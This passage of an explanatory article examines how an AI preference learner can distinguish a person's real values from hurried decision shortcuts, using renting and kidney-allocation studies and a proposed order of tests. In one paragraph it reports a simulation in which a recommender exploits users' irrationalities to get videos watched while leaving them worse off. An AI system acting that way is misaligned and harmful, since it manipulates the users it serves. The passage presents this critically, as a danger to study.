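A learner can also show people their hurried and unhurried choices later and ask whether they would change them. If a renter changes many hurried choices from A to B but few unhurried choices from B to A, the hurried choices were probably a poor guide to what they want. Asking about both kinds matters because people may take a request to reconsider as a sign that they made a mistake.

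People's approval of their earlier choices is weak evidence, though. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments on choice blindness, in which people rating AI answers didn't notice that someone had swapped their preferences. Similarly, a renter who picked flat B might defend flat A if told it was their choice. The paper suggests having people state their criteria before they commit to an answer.

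People who change their minds aren't always correcting a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people judged which gambles it was rational to choose. When the researchers argued for one answer, some participants switched to it. A learner that argues with people about their choices may therefore alter the values it is meant to measure.

Some hurried choices are poor evidence of a person's values only because the person had to pick something. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) discusses models in which people can say that two options are too close to compare, and finds that forcing a choice in such cases creates errors. The paper also treats choice under time pressure as partly random, which fits the many people who become less consistent but not those who switch to a different decision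 rule.

### Learning the rule itself

A more ambitious remedy is to learn each person's decision rule together with their values. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, do this for choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In their model, a person first edits each feature and then adds up the results:

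P(patient 1) = σ(Σ<sub>i</sub> [h<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>1i</sub>) − h<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>2i</sub>)])

where x<sub>1i</sub> is patient 1's score on feature *i*, h<sub>i</sub> is the learned editing rule for that feature, and σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry model. An editing rule might ignore a feature, or count only whether a patient has any dependents. One feature can also change how the person edits another.

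They tested the model on 15 people from one of Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, 40 from the other, and five simulated people who followed rules that real people had described. For each person, they trained the model on 70% of the choices and used it to predict the rest.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned editing rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression, which weighs the raw features | 90% | 89% | 85% |
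| Bradley-Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Drift-diffusion | 89% | 88% | Not tested |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the learned rules predicted choices at most one percentage point better than ordinary logistic regression, and accuracy varied between people by five or six points. The method clearly helps when people follow threshold rules, as the simulated people did, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence that real people do. The learned rules are more useful for describing how a person decides. For one participant, the difference between no dependents and one mattered much more than the difference between one and two, and the extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression.

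The model also can't show that someone stopped at one feature. It always adds up the edited features, so a person who used the lexicographic rule would appear to give one of them a very large value.

Interviews can distinguish between different ways of deciding that lead to the same choices. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to explain their decisions in three kidney allocation dilemmas. Half used thresholds or otherwise transformed the features. In hard cases, eight people based their decision on one prominent feature, while four gave each patient points.

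People had different reasons for basing a decision on one feature. One participant called years of life gained the "number one priority" and considered dependents only when the years were close. This rule is a lexicographic semiorder, and it sounds like a value. Another, struggling with the same dilemma, said that "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". A third thought the advantages cancelled out and used waiting time to break the tie. A learner given only their choices could easily infer a strict priority for all three.

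Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their opinions while explaining them, and many confused the policy they would recommend with how they had decided. People may also invent reasons after deciding. Keswani and colleagues therefore suggest adding short interviews to surveys, which would let a learner check people's explanations against many more choices.

Even a perfectly learned rule only describes how someone decides. Cousins and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the process people use or an idealised version of it. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a video site whose users are more likely to finish a video if it matches their preferences or exploits their irrationalities, but who benefit only from the match. A system that knew users' preferences and irrationalities, and aimed to get videos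 watched, succeeded 77% of the time but left users worse off than if they had done something else. A system that always picked the video users would prefer got it watched 46% of the time and left them better off.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI system should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and working out values from behaviour. Their simulation can't show how to do this, because they labelled each feature as a preference or an irrationality in advance. Learning biases first can harm renters. A letting agency that knows hurried people look only at safety can predict their choices very accurately and use that knowledge to rent them dark, expensive flats.

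### An order of tests

When a learner sees someone put safety first, the order of the tests matters because some results can't be interpreted without earlier ones. For example, if the renter isn't reading the rent, the learner can't use their refusal of a much cheaper flat to infer how they value money.

| Step | Test | What it means if the priority weakens or disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that the choices included pairs in which a trade-off was worth making, and add some if not | The options were too similar or too limited to show a trade-off |
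| 2 | Repeat some pairs, and include some in which one flat is better on everything | Random error produced some or all of the pattern |
| 3 | Remove the deadline, shorten the list and make every fact free and easy to see | The task conditions caused it |
| 4 | Have the person rate each flat's rent and light before choosing | Habit or inattention caused it |
| 5 | Keep improving the less safe flat | The weights are steep but finite |
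| 6 | Ask again some weeks later, and with a matching task | It depends on the moment or on how the question is put |

In step 3, the learner should remove all the burdens at once. If the priority disappears, restoring them one at a time will show which burden was responsible. At any stage, varying the size of the safety lead can reveal a one-attribute rule without changing the conditions.

Few systems could put a person through all six steps for every preference. Steps 1 and 2 often need only existing records, and they will show that many priorities have little support. The later steps are worth doing when a mistake would be serious. Until a learner has done them, it can show the renter a flat of each kind and explain the difference, which is less risky than trading away their safety or hiding every brighter and cheaper flat.

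A seventh step is to ask what the person thinks of the rule. People may endorse the same simple rule on reflection, but for different reasons. One renter may say that safety should come first because nothing else is worth the risk to their child. Another may say that choosing by safety is good enough and saves them the effort of comparing eighty flats. An AI assistant that can compare eighty flats in a second doesn't need to save that effort, so it would serve the second renter better by weighing everything.

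It is therefore useful to ask whether the person would still want to choose by safety alone if somebody else did all the reading and comparing. If they say yes, the learner should treat the rule as the person's own, even if it began as a shortcut. Someone may also want a fixed rule because they know that a sunny living room would tempt them into a street where they would feel unsafe. They would also say yes, and an assistant should respect that, even though their unhurried choices might not follow the rule.

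The learner should ask this before showing the person their past choices, so that the person doesn't just defend them. It should also ask separately what the person does and what they would recommend. When someone endorses putting safety first but keeps choosing flat B with plenty of time, the data can't determine which represents their values. Gorman and Armstrong suggest that the missing assumption could come from meta-preferences, their term for people's views about how to resolve such conflicts. An assistant helping one renter can point out the conflict and ask the renter how to resolve it.
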